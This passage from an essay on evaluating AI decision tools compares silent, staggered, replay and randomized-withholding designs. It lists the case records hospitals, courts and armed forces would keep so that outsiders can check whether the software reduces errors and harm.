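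The designs also differ in how much they withhold the tool from patients. A silent trial delays it for everyone. A staggered rollout withholds little if the hospital cannot train all its staff at once, and replay withholds nothing. Random withholding is the hardest to justify, so it suits tools whose benefit is uncertain, and it needs a rule, agreed beforehand, for stopping once the benefit is clear. Even after that, occasional practice with the tool off may be worthwhile because it keeps staff able to work through an outage.

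*AI as an intervention* calls randomized trials expensive and recommends silent trials as a step before them. Replay can take fairly little staff time. If a second reading takes ten minutes, replaying 400 cases a year takes about 67 hours. If the aided and unaided decisions differ in correctness in a tenth of cases, 400 replays are enough to estimate the difference in error rates to within about three percentage points. A hospital that stores its images can run any future model on them, but once its radiologists have used the tool, it can no longer test how they would have read those images had they never used it.

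Armed forces can reasonably refuse to publish how they find targets, but secrecy only justifies limiting who reads the records, and they still need to keep them. Even Central Command said it could not tell whether AI had been involved at al-Qaim. Inspectors or legislators with security clearance could check the files, and the force could publish totals. Whether it is ethical to withhold software at random also depends on what the software does. Switching off a warning that a school stands next to the target could kill children. Withholding a proposed target from commanders could leave a real threat in place, but it exposes no bystander to attack.

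### What a hospital should record

An outsider can check a hospital's claim that AI reduces errors only if the hospital writes down before launch which errors it will count, how much worse it considers a missed case than a needless treatment, and which humans it will use for comparison. It then needs a file for each case, with names removed.

Before launch, ideally for a full year so that the file covers every season:

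- the clinician's unaided decision, the information available at the time, and the software's silent output
- the outcome, which staff find out in the same way for every patient, or for a random sample of them
- unaided judgments on a fixed set of test cases
- the number of patients seen, tested and treated, and the number waiting or turned away

After launch, the hospital continues all of this and adds:

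- the version of the software, its output, whether the clinician saw it, and the final decision
- how long each clinician has used the tool, and any training or other change introduced with it
- the results of withheld or replayed cases, with the probability of selection

The count of patients waiting or turned away lets an outsider include people the clinic never examined.

### What a court should record

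Courts already keep much of what they need, but often in separate files. Before launch, a court should record, for every arrested person who is eligible for release:

- the charges, the criminal record, and a score that staff calculate but do not show to the judge
- which judge heard the case, and how the court assigned it
- the decision, the amount of any bail, and the dates on which the person left or returned to jail
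- missed hearings and new arrests, with the number of days the person spent out of jail

After launch, the court also records whether the judge saw the score, which versions of the scoring rules and of the framework that turns scores into recommendations were used, the recommendation itself, and the level of supervision. If the court shows judges the score in a random half of cases, it can calculate the change in needless bail, although nobody can observe needless bail itself. If every judge sees the score, the court can still make a weaker comparison if cases are randomly assigned to judges.

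The baseline should include the number of arrests and first hearings, as well as the number of people jailed. If the police start to arrest more people for minor offences, the share of defendants released will probably rise even if judges decide cases the same way as before.

### What an armed force should record

An armed force needs a record of every target that someone considered, including those it never attacked. Before launch, for each one:

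- who proposed it, the evidence they had, and how old that evidence was
- the expected civilian harm, the limit in force at the time, and the minutes spent on checks
- who approved or rejected it, and why
- for every attack, a finding on who died, which investigators make in the same way whether or not anyone complains
- for a sample of rejected targets, what later became of them, including any attack they carried out

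Once the software is in use, the force adds to its records the software's version and output, whether it proposed the target, checked it or warned against it, and whether the officer followed it. The records should also include targets the software removed from a list. Analysts working without the software should then review a random sample of the proposals, including some with planted errors, such as a civilian building still labelled as military.

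The volume record shows how many targets people and software proposed, approved and attacked each month, and how many civilians were killed. A cleared inspector could use it to calculate both the error rate and the total harm. Because investigators confirm many civilian deaths late, the inspector should compare strikes using the deaths confirmed within the same period after each attack, such as two years.
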